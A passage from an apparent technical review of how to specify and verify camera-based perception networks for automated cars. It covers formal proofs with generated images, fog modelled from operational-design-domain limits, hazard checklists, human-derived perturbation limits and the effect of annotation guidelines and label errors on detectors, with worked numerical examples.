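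This figure can be misleading because γ is a share of all images, not just those with bends. Suppose that 1% of images show a strong right bend and the recogniser misses half of them. Then γ is 0.5%, so the guarantee holds with 99.5% probability, even though the proof leaves out half of the images with strong right bends. A safety case should use the miss rate among images with bends, which is 50% in this example.

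The images the recogniser misses are also likely to include the most dangerous ones. If the Audi network's early layers don't detect a faint bend, the recogniser can't detect it either, because it receives only those layers' output. The proof then leaves out the images on which the network is most likely to steer the wrong way. An independent set of labelled images, including difficult ones, would help engineers estimate how often this happens.

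Cheng and colleagues used data from a section of the German A9 motorway to prove that, under these conditions, the network never suggests steering far left in a right bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight on, which would also take the car off the road. They suspect the network itself is the reason.

For some other conditions, such as vehicles in adjacent lanes, the recogniser did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that the last layers tend to discard information the network doesn't need for its output. Attaching the recogniser to an earlier layer might recover this information, but the verifier would then have to analyse more of the network.

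### Generating the images

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replace the camera with a learned image generator. They train it as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator's inputs are an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that account for other variation, such as the position of the painted dashes. The generator's output feeds into a small taxiing network, so the verifier searches over four numbers instead of 128 pixels.

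They divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For most of these cells, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. The exceptions on the runway were cells near its edge where the aircraft points outwards. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error below 10 degrees, reaches a small area around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

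These results hold only for images the generator can produce. One version drew the runway only between the dashes on its centre line, so a proof based on it would not have covered any image with a dash in view. Katz and colleagues saw this in the generated images and used a better version. They also compared the two versions by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest image each generator could make. But all the training images came from a simulator and showed the same 200-metre stretch of runway. If that stretch has no crossing runway, the measurement can't show that the generator is unable to draw one.

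*Generate and Verify* (2020) explains that when a proof fails, the verifier returns the state in which the network fails, and the generator turns that state into an image. Engineers can use the image to see why the proof failed and judge whether a real camera might produce it.

The extra inputs of a GAN have no physical meaning, so engineers can't tell which conditions a range of them covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes these inputs, but its generator then produces only one image for each state. Akinwande and colleagues use physical quantities as the extra inputs instead. In their colour version of the emergency braking system, the extra input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so engineers can tell that the proof covers every height of the sun but not rain or other traffic.

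### Image sizes and proof times

The images and networks in these studies are small:

| Study | Image | Network under test | Amount of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Rinard | 32 × 32, grey | 2 convolutional layers, then 100 neurons | 15 hours on 40 processors |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | 16 × 16, black and white | 2 layers of 128 neurons | 76 seconds for each of 4,096 regions |
| Estornell and colleagues | 100 × 100, colour | 6 layers | Up to 26 seconds per time step for the image bounds alone |
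| Katz and colleagues | 8 × 16, grey | Small taxiing network, plus a generator with 4 layers of 256 neurons | 16,384 cells |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 32 × 32, colour | Perception network with 98,000 parameters | 550 GPU-hours for 82% of 10,000 cells |

Images of these sizes are too small for engineers to pose the question about a pedestrian at 50 metres. In a 32-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall at that distance is less than one pixel tall. For the person to be 50 pixels tall, the image would have to be about 1,700 pixels wide. A square image of that width would have about 2,800 times as many pixels as a 32-by-32 one.

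A larger network also makes the proof slower. In 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells with the perception network in the table, but only 10 with one of 1.73 million parameters. The larger network was more accurate, though, with an average distance error of 17 centimetres instead of 38.

Computing time also grows with the number of conditions. Yang and Rinard varied only the camera's sideways position and angle. Adding one more quantity, divided into 100 steps, would increase their computing time from 15 hours to about two months on the same machines. A pedestrian's position, height, posture and clothing would each add at least one quantity, and the street behind the pedestrian would add more.

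For production cars, complete proofs of this kind are therefore most realistic for simple objects with standard shapes, such as signs. The recogniser method can handle much larger networks because it skips the pixels, and it is the only one of these methods whose developers applied it to a carmaker's network. For a pedestrian detector, the method's value would depend on how often the recogniser misses the same pedestrians as the detector.

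## Deriving image changes from operating conditions

Engineers can often describe how fog or a tilted camera would change a given picture of a pedestrian, even though nobody can describe every such picture. A *semantic perturbation* is an image change that corresponds to a change in the world, such as fog or a tilted camera. It usually has only a few parameters, such as fog density, and the operational design domain (ODD) can supply their ranges. If the car may drive whenever visibility is at least 100 metres, the network must find the pedestrian in a given picture at every fog density that leaves at least 100 metres of visibility.

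To derive such a property, engineers list the conditions in the ODD and keep those that affect the camera. They then write each condition's effect on the image as a formula and take the range of the formula's parameters from weather records or manufacturing tolerances.

### Conditions and their measures

In ISO 34503, ISO (2023) set out a standard hierarchy of conditions for describing an ODD. Its main branches are scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car itself). The standard grew out of a British specification, BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), which attaches a measure to many of the conditions:

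| Condition | Measure | Suggested bands |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | Light below 2.5, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 |
| Snow | Visibility | Light above 1 km, moderate 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
| Fog | Distance over which a light beam falls to 5% of its strength | None |
| Light | Lux | Day above 2,000, night below 1 |

Some of these measures are much more useful than others for describing an image. The measure for fog can be used directly in a formula. A rainfall of 7.6 millimetres per hour doesn't determine how the image will look, because the effect also depends on the size of the drops and how many land on the lens. Weather records also need a margin, because BSI warns that the rainfall at the car's exact location can be significantly higher than the reported average.

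Deciding which conditions matter takes judgement. In the lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues keep road surface quality as a condition but suggest that air temperature may be irrelevant to a lane detector. They want developers to record every condition they drop. This is a sensible precaution, because another York study from the same year lists extreme temperature among the conditions that can degrade a camera's images (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*).

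### A checklist for the path of light

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method of risk analysis that uses *guide words* such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Engineers divide a system into parts, list the quantities that describe each part, and use the guide words to consider how each quantity could deviate and what would happen if it did.

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They divided the process into seven parts: the light sources, the medium between the scene and the camera, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Pairing 52 parameters with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations, which the team took a year to work through. They produced 947 entries, because a combination can have several meanings.

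The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* covers fog under the medium. Combining "less" with "transparency" gives a medium that is thicker than expected and reduces contrast, while combining "remote" with "transparency" gives distant objects that are too faint to detect. Another entry covers the shadow that the camera can cast onto the scene when the light source is behind it. TaxiNet had a similar problem with the aircraft's own shadow. BSI's specification records whether the sun is in front of the vehicle or behind it, but someone could easily fill in that entry without thinking of a shadow.

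Zendel and colleagues tested the checklist on stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 entries relevant and searched three public datasets for them. KITTI, the set of driving recordings, contained the most, with 76. The experts also outlined the affected areas in the images, where six stereo algorithms made 1.05 to 2.23 times as many errors as in the images as a whole. So the hazards make the task harder, and an algorithm can score well on a public dataset that contains only about a quarter of them.

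The entries contain no quantities, though. "Thicker than expected" could mean a light mist or dense smoke, so the ODD has to supply the range. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022) presents a later guide-word method from York and uses the results to inform the system's design and verification.

### Fog as a formula

The standard model, as given in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), mixes the clear picture with the glow of the fog:

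I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

J is a pixel's brightness in clear air, and I is its brightness in fog. A is the *airlight*, the brightness of the fog itself. The share t of the object's light that reaches the camera falls as the distance d or the fog's density β increases.

Weather stations report visibility instead of β. A report from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography (1979) defines daytime visibility as the distance at which a person can see a black object against the horizon, and finds that this distance corresponds to a contrast of about 5%. If V is the visibility, then exp(−βV) = 0.05, so β = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V.

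For a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre. An object 50 metres away keeps exp(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast. If a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 0.2 and the airlight is 0.8, the coat's brightness in fog is 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.78, or about 0.67. The fog changes the coat's brightness by 0.47, about 15 times the per-pixel limit of 8/255, or 0.031, often used in research on local robustness.

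| Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | Brightness of the coat | Change, as a multiple of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 86% | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| 600 m | 78% | 0.33 | 4.2 |
| 300 m | 61% | 0.44 | 7.5 |
| 150 m | 37% | 0.58 | 12.1 |
| 100 m | 22% | 0.67 | 14.9 |

Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 kilometre, so even the thinnest fog changes this pixel by more than the usual limit. Raising the limit to 0.47 wouldn't help, because the permitted images would then include some in which the coat is exactly as bright as the wall behind it, and no detector could find the pedestrian in those.

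The table also shows which conditions a test dataset leaves out. *SynFog* (2024), a set of simulated foggy street scenes, uses visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres. A network that passes on all of these images has not been tested at the 22% contrast that an ODD with a visibility limit of 100 metres would require.

The car's speed and braking determine the distance in the formula. At 50 km/h, the gently braking car from the first section has to detect a pedestrian about 30 metres ahead. With 100 metres of visibility, 41% of the pedestrian's contrast remains at that distance. At 30 km/h, the car stops in 8.7 metres, so detection at 15 metres is early enough, and 64% of the contrast remains. Lowering the speed limit in fog therefore makes the network's task easier without retraining.

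### Proofs about fog and tilted cameras

As with the bright bar in the previous section, a proof works better if one parameter controls all the pixels. In fog, that parameter is the density. Suppose the pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 0.2, the wall behind it has a brightness of 0.6, and both are 50 metres away. A very simple detector reports a pedestrian if the wall is at least 0.1 brighter than the coat. The ODD requires a visibility of at least 200 metres, so t is at least 0.47.

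If the verifier gives each pixel its own range, the coat can be as bright as 0.52 and the wall as dark as 0.6. The guaranteed difference is only 0.08, so the proof fails. But those two values occur at different fog densities. If the verifier uses the same t for both pixels, the airlight cancels out and the difference is 0.4 × t, which is at least 0.19, so the proof succeeds. Solving 0.4 × t = 0.1 also shows that the detector works down to a visibility of 108 metres, which engineers could use as the limit of the ODD.

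This was easy because both objects were at the same distance. Now add a parked car 25 metres away. If a share q of its light reaches the camera, the share for the pedestrian is q², since the light passes through twice as much fog. As the fog thickens, the two brightness values follow a curve, but most verifiers work with straight lines. They therefore enclose the curve between two lines. For visibilities of 100 metres or more, q lies between 0.47 and 1, and these bounds hold:

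1.47q − 0.541 ≤ q² ≤ 1.47q − 0.47

The gap between the lines is 0.07, which allows the coat's brightness to vary by an extra 0.04, more than 8/255. Splitting the range of q into four equal parts and drawing new lines for each reduces the gap 16-fold, so the extra variation is less than one brightness step (1/255). The verifier must then complete four proofs instead of one.

Other changes differ in how nonlinear they are. Brightening an image adds the same amount to every pixel, so each pixel's value rises linearly until it reaches its maximum. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the weights change nonlinearly as the blur gets wider.

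Rotation is harder. If a factory mounts cameras to within one degree of the intended angle, a point at the edge of an image 1,920 pixels wide can move by about 17 pixels in either direction. A pixel there might show dark asphalt at one angle and a white lane marking at another, so bounds covering the whole range of angles would barely restrict its value. Dividing the range so that points at the edge move by at most one pixel within each proof requires about 34 proofs for each photograph. Dividing three parameters this finely would require about 39,000 proofs for each photograph.

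Akinwande and colleagues' proofs about the height of the sun and Estornell and colleagues' bounds for rotating objects are certified results of this kind, but the images in both studies are far too small to show a distant pedestrian in any detail.

A fog proof covers a range of fog densities for only one photograph, but engineers can use random sampling to estimate how often the proof would succeed with other people, clothes and streets. If they choose 1,000 photographs independently at random from the car's encounters with pedestrians and the proof succeeds for all of them, they can be 95% confident that it would fail for fewer than about 0.3% of such photographs.

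### Adding conditions step by step

A network that tolerates each of two conditions alone may fail when they occur together. The simple detector above still works in fog with 200 metres of visibility, where the difference in brightness is 0.19. It also works in clear air with a dirty lens that halves all contrast, where the difference is 0.2. With both the fog and the dirty lens, the difference drops to 0.09 and the detector misses the pedestrian.

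BSI advises developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with strong wind, and notes that a plain checklist may not capture how conditions depend on one another. Written rules can capture these dependencies, for example by allowing motorway driving only in dry weather.

In their lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues in the York group build up the operational design domain (ODD) from partial operational domains (PODs). They start with one domain, POD₀, which has sunny weather in their illustration, and write the performance requirements for it. They then change a condition that affects the network, such as the weather from sun to rain, and merge the new domain with the first. If they find another relevant condition in a new domain, they have to update the requirements.

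This gives developers a manageable order of work, and a failure in a new domain points to the condition that changed. But whether the result covers combinations of conditions depends on how the team carries out the steps. With five conditions at three levels each, changing one condition at a time gives 11 domains, while combining them in every possible way gives 243. A team that merges "sunny" with "rainy" hasn't necessarily tested a low sun shining on a wet road. The study leaves the detailed specification of the domains to future work.

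The camera study shows how quickly the numbers grow. Shahbeigi and colleagues list 22 sources of image degradation in five groups and combine the levels within each group:

| Group | Example | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

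That makes 252 combinations. Each one sets the conditions for a performance requirement, such as that the detector must find pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. But a scratched lens and low light are in different groups, so no combination has to include both. Combining all five groups would produce about 81 million combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues plan to develop ways of choosing the most critical ones. One option is to estimate how often each combination occurs, as Salay and colleagues do for viewing conditions in their safety case.

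The levels are also defined circularly. In the study's example, a scratch counts as "low" if the network can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection. A requirement that the network work with "low" scratches is then met by definition, and one for "high" scratches is impossible to meet. To avoid this, engineers would have to define the levels by something they can measure on the lens, such as the scratch's width or the share of light it scatters.

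The study also leaves out faults that only slow the camera down or make it drop frames, because they don't alter the pixels. These faults still matter for safety, because the gently braking car can tolerate four missed frames, and a dropped frame counts as one of them just as a false negative does.

### Changes that people tolerate

Weather records can supply a range for fog, but not for how blurred or noisy an image may be. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) instead take the range from human performance, on the principle that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the network's.

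They selected eight types of image change using CV-HAZOP and recruited about 2,000 participants online. Each image appeared for 0.2 seconds, and participants decided whether it contained a car. For each type of change, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images, and five judged each original. Nobody saw two versions of the same image.

Hu and colleagues measured the size of a change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1, where the measure finds none of the original visual information. They then looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly, and the point at which people began to give different answers from those for barely altered images. The results for the main dataset, ImageNet, were:

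| Change | Limit for accuracy | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For image changes within the first limit, the network must be at least as accurate as it is on the original images. For changes within the second limit, its answers must stay as consistent as they are under barely visible changes. Developers can check the second requirement on any collection of images because they don't need correct labels.

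Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers on randomly altered images, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. With Gaussian noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. The tests also exposed weaknesses that an existing benchmark had missed, because many of the benchmark's images contain only small changes.

The method gives a reason for the size of the permitted change, whereas the usual choice of 8/255 has none. But it has weaknesses as a safety requirement. The network only has to match its own accuracy on clear images, so in one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, a network that recognises one image in three both before and after the change meets the accuracy requirement. The requirement also concerns an average, so a network can meet it and still fail on some images that every participant recognised.

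The limits also depend on the size of the experiment, since a test on a small sample can miss a real drop in performance. If people normally get 95% right and a group contains 100 answers, a standard test detects a drop only when 90 or fewer are correct. With 10,000 answers, it would detect a drop to 94.6%. A smaller experiment therefore tends to produce a wider range and a stricter requirement for the network.

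Hu and colleagues note that the limits apply only to images like those in the experiment. For frost, the limit for accuracy was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, whose images have a much lower resolution. They also acknowledge that they drew the changes evenly from the whole range, although heavy snow matters less in the tropics. They accept that human performance may seem too hard for a network to match, but argue that the comparison is fair because people and networks are given the same images and the people have little time.

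Limits that are fair to the network aren't necessarily safe, though. A driver who can barely see through fog slows down, while the participants could only answer "car" or "not car". The limits don't depend on the car's speed or brakes, so they may be stricter than necessary at 15 metres and too lenient at 50.

### When real weather differs from the formula

A proof about fog covers only fog as the formula describes it, and the result can depend on how the formula is applied. The formula describes the mixing of light, but cameras usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale. If the stored value is roughly the light intensity raised to the power 1/2.2, converting the coat and the airlight to intensities before mixing them gives a final brightness of 0.72 instead of 0.67. This difference of 0.05 is larger than 8/255, so a network could be provably safe for one version and fail on the other.

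The formula also needs the distance to the object in every pixel, but the depth data for real photographs have gaps and errors. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) therefore adds fog to computer-generated streets, where the distances are complete and exact. This solves the distance problem, but the images no longer show real streets.

The simplest version assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere, as *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) does when it adds fog to street photographs. A thick patch between the car and a pedestrian violates this assumption. At night, headlights brighten the fog near the car much more than the fog farther away, so the airlight can no longer be treated as a single value.

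Checking the formula against real fog takes careful measurement. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026) describes an experiment with a chamber only 114 millimetres long, filled by a theatrical fog machine. The researchers used the formula to guide their simulated fog but didn't estimate β from the real images, because they hadn't separately calibrated the display, the camera and the brightness of the fog. A carmaker that wants to rely on a proof for 100 metres of visibility would need real images taken with those calibrations, preferably on a road.

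The car must also detect when visibility falls below the limit. According to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, weather stations measure how far a light beam travels before it loses 95% of its strength, which is close but not identical to visibility based on contrast. A station may also be several kilometres from the car. ISO 34503 doesn't cover the requirements for monitoring conditions while driving, so the developers must derive those separately.

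Some conditions will be missing from the list. ISO states that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything that occurs where the car drives, and calls for fallback manoeuvres when the car leaves its ODD. These work for fog, which the car can measure and compare with a limit. They are much less reliable for a condition that nobody thought of, because the car may have no sensor or threshold for recognising it. For example, if nobody had listed the aircraft's own shadow, TaxiNet would have been inside its ODD on every sunny afternoon.

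## Labelled data and annotation guidelines as the specification

Nobody has a formula for which images show a pedestrian, so carmakers pay people to draw boxes around the pedestrians in large numbers of frames. They train the network on some of the frames and test it on others, counting an output as correct if it matches the label. The labellers follow an *annotation guideline*, written instructions on what to mark and how. For most perception networks, the labels and the guideline are the only working definition of a correct output.

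*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) calls training data a large, indirect part of the design specification because engineers can't design a network's parameters by hand but can design the data. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) treats a dataset as a specification written out case by case, and calls for developers to validate every input and answer before training. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that a dataset must meet the same standards as written requirements, including correctness, completeness and consistency.

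If the labels define correct behaviour, engineers have to derive the labelling rules from the car's safety requirements. They rarely do.

### What a guideline decides

Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, describe a widely used rule that classifies a person with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian and a person with both feet on the vehicle as a rider. A cyclist waiting at a red light with one foot on the ground therefore counts as a pedestrian. Labellers can't apply the rule when a parked car hides the person's legs. Schwirten and colleagues conclude that no finite set of rules covers every case. Longer guidelines also cause errors, because labellers can't remember all the rules.

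The one-foot rule has another drawback for a car that tracks people over time. The waiting cyclist's class changes from pedestrian to rider when the light turns green, and the class of somebody pushing a scooter with one foot changes with every push. Labels that follow the rule perfectly would therefore break the requirement that an object keep its class. The Uber car that crashed in Tempe would have erased the person's previous positions at each such change.

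Different datasets also answer the same questions differently. Liao, Acuna and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets*, compared several collections of street images, including Waymo, nuImages and Cityscapes:

| Case | One rule | Another rule |
|---|---|---|
| Person riding a bicycle | One box around both (Waymo) | Separate labels for each (Cityscapes) |
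| Parked bicycle | No label (Waymo) | Label it (nuImages) |
| Partly hidden object | Box the visible part (Waymo) | Estimate the hidden part (nuImages) |
| Construction vehicle | Include the hydraulic arm (Waymo) | Leave out the arm (nuImages) |

The choice between these rules can affect safety, though any of them may be reasonable for some purpose. Suppose a pedestrian is 25 metres away and a parked car hides the lower 70 centimetres of their body. The camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road, and the software assumes that the person touches the ground at the bottom of the box. If the box covers only the visible part of the body, the software places the pedestrian 50 metres away. The gently braking car needs 24.1 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it has to brake almost at once, but it would appear to have 26 metres to spare.

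A minimum box size also limits the distance at which people are labelled. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) reports that the guidelines for the KITTI driving recordings set a minimum box height of 25 pixels. With a focal length of 720 pixels, roughly that of KITTI's cameras, an adult 1.7 metres tall falls below this minimum beyond 49 metres, and a child 1.1 metres tall beyond 32 metres. A team that needs to detect children at 50 metres would therefore find no labels for them at that distance.

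### What labellers and their customers report

*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations in Europe. It identifies five challenges: rare cases, ambiguous wording, changing requirements, inconsistent requirements and a lack of resources.

Even basic labelling decisions can be unclear, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Labellers may also interpret an instruction to mark "only visible parts" differently. When a customer adds a new property in the middle of a project, finished batches go back for correction, and one interviewee's team couldn't tell which version of the annotations had caused which problem. Another interviewee described a cut in manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. A third estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three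 times as much as labelling properly at the start. These are individual accounts, so they don't establish how often such problems occur.

An earlier study, *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), found similar problems through interviews with 19 people at five companies in the Swedish car industry. One interviewee was less concerned about bounding boxes that are two pixels off than about an object's class changing from one image to the next because hundreds of labellers read the instructions differently. An engineer at a supplier said that customers typically demand that the system never miss a pedestrian, which the engineer then has to break down into feasible requirements for each component. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports that practitioners find it difficult to connect data and annotations to the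 quality of the model and of the resulting function.

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 annotation errors, compiled from interviews. Six concern completeness (such as missing attributes or rare cases), five accuracy (such as wrong classes or badly fitting boxes) and seven consistency (such as disagreement between labellers). One interviewee complained about 140-page guidelines. Another warned that boxes drawn too small cause problems for collision avoidance.

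Four industry experts reviewed the list and found it useful. One compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers use for hardware. But Saeeda and colleagues began with 64 types of error and dropped those that came up three times or fewer, so a rare but deadly error could be missing. One expert suggested adding a rating of severity and probability, which would help because the list doesn't show which errors a particular car can tolerate.

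According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), perception should ideally detect everything that affects the car's control decisions and nothing else. An interviewee described a guideline that asked for "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining them. This leaves labellers to do the work of hazard analysis by deciding which people could matter to the car, perhaps within 20 seconds per image, and without knowing the car's speed or how hard it can brake.

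### A template that gives reasons

Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose two documents to make these decisions explicit. In the first, the *Annotation Negotiation Card*, the carmaker, its supplier and the labelling company agree on the purpose of the data, the operating conditions, legal limits, classes, quality checks and who may change the rules. The second is a set of individual rules in a fixed form:

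*When [trigger], in [context], the annotator shall [action], with [constraint].*

Each rule also has a reason, a test and a link back to the card. For example, if the lower half of a pedestrian on a city street is hidden, the labeller must draw a box around the whole estimated body, including where the feet touch the ground, because the software needs that point to predict the person's path. This rule would prevent the 25-metre error calculated above, provided the labeller estimates the position of the feet correctly.

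The worked example is an emergency braking system for cities. Labellers must ignore reflections in shop windows, since these could make the car brake when nobody is there. They label people on bicycles and scooters as riders but people pushing them as pedestrians, because riders usually move faster and the car must brake earlier for them. Wheelchair users also count as riders but get an extra label, because the usual speed for riders would be wrong for them.

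The card also requires labellers to find more than 99% of road users and inspectors to check 10% of each weekly batch of 1,000 frames. At least 5% of the road users in the data must be children. Peng and colleagues don't derive the 99% from a crash rate or a braking distance. Suppose the 100 inspected frames contain 300 road users, 15 of them children. If the labellers missed one child in ten and nobody else, they would still find 99.5% of all road users, and the batch would pass. The inspectors would also have about a one in five chance of seeing no missed child. A separate limit for children would keep the overall rate from hiding these misses, and checking more frames would make the inspectors more likely to see one.

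Peng and colleagues filled in the template for the braking system, a simplified case based on published safety cases, and then compared its fields with the 18 annotation errors. The card addresses 29 of the 44 root causes behind these errors, the rules address 18, and every error has at least one cause that the template covers. This shows that the template has a place for most of the necessary decisions, but nobody had yet tested in a working project whether labellers who use it make fewer mistakes. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement may have biased the comparison, and that no template prevents fatigue.

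### How labels change a detector

Schwirten and colleagues measured what happens when developers discard ambiguous labels. They define the ambiguity α of an object from people's answers to the question of whether it is a human being. If n people answer, y of them say yes and u can't tell:

α = 1 − 2 × (1 − u/n) × | y/(n − u) − ½ |

If five out of ten people say yes, three say no and two can't tell, the ambiguity α is 0.8. If everyone says yes, it is 0. To save money, Schwirten and colleagues used a model to estimate the answers for EuroCity Persons, a large pedestrian dataset. They removed every object with an ambiguity of 0.65 or more from the training data and trained a detector on the rest.

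The new detector had fewer false positives and a better log-average miss rate, except on heavily hidden people. But its recall fell slightly in every test, most of all for them, because removing ambiguous objects removes many hidden ones. Schwirten and colleagues recommend this kind of pruning, even for safety-critical uses, if developers check that the remaining data are representative. For a car that has to stop for people stepping out from behind parked vehicles, the loss of recall may matter more than the better log-average miss rate. Removing ambiguous objects from the test data is riskier still, because it improved every score for both detectors without making either better at finding people.

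Liao and colleagues studied the effect of combining datasets labelled under different rules. They trained one network to draw boxes in the style of the first dataset and another to convert these boxes into the style of the second. They then used the converting network on the first dataset's labels. Across four combinations of datasets and three types of detector, this raised mean average precision by an average of 1.88 points over simply merging the data. Some simpler conversions made the detectors worse. The gain is modest, but it came from changing only the labels, which confirms that a detector learns its labellers' habits as well as the appearance of objects.

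*The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets* (Chan, Li and colleagues, 2024) relabelled the same images of vehicles three times. Better labels improved mean average precision by up to 9%. Of the original boxes, 8.2% were clearly wrong, and about 10% of the new labels remained open to interpretation even with written criteria. One of the three detectors did worse when trained with the wrong boxes deleted, possibly because it had fewer examples to learn from.

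One of the new sets ignored vehicles smaller than 15 by 15 pixels, on the grounds that distant vehicles are no immediate danger. With KITTI's cameras, a car 1.5 metres high is 15 pixels tall at 72 metres, which leaves ample room to stop at 50 km/h. At 130 km/h, even hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 82 metres, so a stationary car could be too close to avoid by the time the labels required the network to detect it. Chan and colleagues note, however, that the minimum can be adapted to the use case.

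### Pedestrians missing from KITTI

Penquitt and colleagues checked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 KITTI images. Several people searched each image for pedestrians, and others answered short questions about each bounding box, such as whether it contained a real human and what that person was doing. Each box received 48 answers on average.

The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. Counting only clear cases of at least 25 pixels, outside regions marked "don't care" in KITTI, the team found 97 people with no label and 109 with badly fitting boxes. These 206 errors amount to about 18% of the original labels and errors combined. With looser criteria, the share rises to 49%.

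These gaps distort test results in both directions. A detector that finds all 97 unlabelled people gets 97 false positives, so its measured precision can't exceed about 90%. A detector that misses the same people as the labellers can have a measured recall of 100%. The second error is more dangerous, and more likely than it may seem, because small and partly hidden people are difficult for both labellers and networks.

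Software can search for label errors by comparing the labels with a trained detector's output. If the detector finds a person where there is no label, somebody checks the image. Penquitt and colleagues tested several such methods on 330 known errors. The boxes from one detector could reveal at most 260 of them and those from another at most 186, so the second missed 44%. When no minimum size was set, the methods missed up to 66%.

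The main limitation is that the software can't find a missing label if the detector also misses the pedestrian. The remaining errors are therefore the ones on which the detector and the labels agree, and a test on those labels would count the detector's mistakes as correct. Using a different type of detector for the search would help somewhat, but a safety case also needs a sample of images that people have searched from scratch.

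Quick corrections can make labels worse. When people only answered "Is the object a pedestrian?", the new labels introduced several hundred errors, more than they removed. Validating a box thoroughly took about two minutes of human work, which is practical for a test set of a few thousand pedestrians but much less so for millions of training images.

### Are the boxes accurate enough?

A guideline also sets how precise a box must be. The pedestrian-crossing study limits position errors to 50 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues require each labelled box to contain the entire pedestrian and to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. They explain that if a label cut off an arm, a detector could match the label and still break the position limit. Boxes that are too large would mark free space as occupied by pedestrians and make the car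 unusable. They give no reason for choosing 10%, although the study contains enough numbers to check it against the position limit.

Suppose the car has a single camera and infers distance from the height of the box. If the person is H metres tall, the box is h pixels tall and the focal length is f pixels, the formula from the bright-bar example gives the distance d:

d = fH/h

If the network learns to draw boxes that are 10% too tall, the car calculates that a person 50 metres away is 50/1.1, or 45.5, metres away. The error is 4.5 metres, but the tolerance is 50 centimetres. To stay within it, boxes could be at most 1% too tall. For a person who is 50 pixels tall in the image, that is half a pixel, and no labeller can reliably draw boxes that precisely.

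This error would make the car brake early. A wrong assumption about the person's height can make it brake late. If the software assumes that everyone is 1.7 metres tall, it will estimate that a 1.2-metre-tall child who is 50 metres away is about 71 metres away, even if the box is perfect.

The study's own car has a stereo camera, so the height of the box matters much less. The width still affects the sideways position, but for a person 60 centimetres wide, a 10% error is only 6 centimetres. The same labelling rule is therefore probably adequate for this car and nine times too loose for a car that relies on box height. A box that is 10% too large in both directions has 21% more area, and the extra pixels show the background. If the software averages the stereo distance over the whole box, a wall behind the pedestrian can still distort the result.

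### Auditing the examples

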